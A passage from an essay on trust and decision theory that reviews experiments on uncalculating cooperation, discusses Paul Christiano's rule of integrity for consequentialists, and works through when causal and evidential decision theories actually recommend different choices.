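### Experiments on uncalculating helpers

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments testing the claim in its title. One let participants choose whether to learn the exact cost of cooperating, and the other measured how long they thought about the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating if others could see how they decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators did later prove more trustworthy.

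Hoffman and Nowak, who helped develop the envelope game, also worked on these experiments, so an independent replication is especially useful. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, published their hypotheses and methods beforehand, then ran five online experiments, each with 1,306 pairs of people in the United Kingdom. They describe the effects in the earlier work as generally small to medium.

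In the experiment closest to the original, the helper in each pair read about a player who had trusted someone with 10 pence and got nothing back. The helper had 10 pence of her own and could use some of it to help the victim. She knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10 pence, and she could check the exact cost before deciding. It was always 5 pence. Her partner then received 10 pence and could send her any part of it. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and she chose what share to return. If he sent everything, she had to return a third of the resulting 30 pence for him to break even. All the partners knew whether she had helped, but only half could also take into account whether she had checked the cost.

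Engeler and Raihani held the act fixed and varied the reasoning, with real people as the observers. They again found that not checking the cost of helping signals trustworthiness, but their evidence that observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones was mixed. The second finding matters more to someone deciding how to think, because not checking can be a good sign of character and still bring her no added trust if observers don't respond to it.

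Even a clear result would not show what the observers were rewarding. Someone who sends more to an uncalculating helper may expect to get more back, or he may simply like such people. An experimenter could separate the two motives by guaranteeing him a fixed return whatever the helper decided. If he still sent more to an uncalculating helper, he would be rewarding her reasoning for its own sake.

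Observers may also care what people calculate about. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that we want politicians to think hard about how many people a war would kill, but not about whether it would get them reelected. Engeler and Raihani therefore expected observers to prefer people who checked how much a punishment would hurt its target before imposing it. Their results for punishment were inconclusive. When participants could check the *personal cost* of punishing a cheat, those who didn't check were more trustworthy than those who did, but only among participants who decided not to punish.

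We can learn from these experiments which ways of thinking are associated with being trusted, but not whether acting on them is rational. Returning the money costs the helper something and gains her nothing, since the game is anonymous and her partner has no further move. Gauthier and Parfit could accept the same data and still disagree about whether the trustworthy helpers were rational to return it.

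### Christiano's rule of integrity

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who worked on the FairBot results, offers a rule for people who want to judge acts by their consequences and still be trustworthy. He compares the consequences of his options, but pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is tempted to pass on a friend's secret, he counts the harm that would follow if the friend had known this in advance, since the friend would probably not have told him.

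Suppose that passing on the secret would gain him $50 and that his friend's confidence is worth $300 to him. Under the rule, he counts the whole $300 as lost if he tells, so he keeps the secret. But with the accuracy in the earlier example, being a man who tells would reduce his chance of being trusted by only 14 percentage points, from 84% to 70%. His expected loss would be $42, which is less than the $50 gain, so telling would be slightly better as a policy adopted in advance. If his friend's confidence were worth $10,000, the expected loss would be $1,400, and he should keep the secret under either calculation. The measured accuracy supports the rule when trust is worth many times what he could gain by betraying it, but not when the two are closer.

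Besides people's ability to read faces, Christiano lists several things that shape what others expect of him: their past experience with him, their experience with people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he might do, and their impressions of his character. He argues that these influences must add up to 100 percent, and that each gives him a reason to act with integrity. Pretending that his choice determines what people expect should then lead to much the same decisions as considering each influence separately.

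This argument overlooks that people's expectations can come from things unconnected with what he will do. If a stranger trusts him because of his expensive coat, the coat counts toward the 100 percent, and he can betray the stranger without having made that trust any less likely. The experiments suggest that much of what strangers expect of each other comes from such things. The argument also depends on which decision theory one uses, as Christiano acknowledges. Some of his reasons apply only because he uses an updateless theory, and a causal theorist would count only the effects on what people will think of him from now on.

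His argument about getting caught doesn't depend on an updateless theory. Suppose Alice has either a 50 percent or a 5 percent chance of noticing that Bob has cheated her. Bob may have just as much to lose in the second case, because Alice has reason to react more strongly if she catches him. She has fewer chances to learn how he behaves when he is hard to catch, so she learns more from catching him once. She also needs a harsher response to deter him, and people are especially suspicious of anyone who cheats when it looks safe. If her reaction costs him $200 in the first case and $2,000 in the second, his expected loss is $100 either way.

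The compensation can't continue indefinitely, because Alice can't take more from Bob than her trust is worth to him. If her trust is worth $2,000 and the chance of discovery is 1 percent, his expected loss is only $20. Christiano accepts that the argument fails when nobody could ever find out, but considers this a very special case, since Bob would have to escape every kind of scrutiny at once. The experiments on strangers don't measure how much trust people withdraw after a rare discovery, so this part of his case rests on the argument alone.

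Observers who dislike calculation create another problem for the rule. A person who follows it step by step calculates what she would gain by breaking a promise before deciding to keep it, and in the envelope game the lender would stop lending to her for that. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a later post, argues that we more readily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect her reputation, and that we may be suspicious of anyone who values integrity purely for its consequences. Part of Christiano's answer is that he usually doesn't do the calculation. He thinks integrity works best when it is straightforward, and that always keeping to it is much simpler than working out when he could get away with less.

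Six years after writing *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano commented that he still broadly endorsed it but was less sure about the subject. He had become more hesitant about retaliating against people who wrong him, and more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences.

### How often the choice of theory matters

*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, argues that realistic cases in which decision theories disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem. The experiments help to explain why. By the time Frank's players chose, they had finished talking and could no longer change what their partners had seen in them. In that respect they were in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor somewhat better than chance.

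But even an evidential theorist would usually have defected. Suppose her partner expects her to cooperate 84 percent of the time when she will and 70 percent of the time when she won't, and that he cooperates exactly when he expects her to. By the evidential formula, cooperating is then worth 0.84 × $2 = $1.68, and defecting is worth 0.70 × $3 + 0.30 × $1 = $2.40. Causal theory also recommends defecting, so she doesn't need to choose between the two theories. The evidential theorist would cooperate only if the two percentages differed by more than 50 points, whereas a tenth of a point is enough to change her choice in Newcomb's problem, where the stakes are far more lopsided.

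Real choices with stakes like that do occur, including the traveler's, but in most of them the act still has some effect on what other people will think. If refusing to pay the driver has a 1 in 100 chance of costing the traveler a job worth $150,000, refusing costs him $1,500 on average, so a causal theorist will also pay the $1,000. The theories recommend different choices only if the traveler is nearly certain that nobody who matters to him will ever find out.
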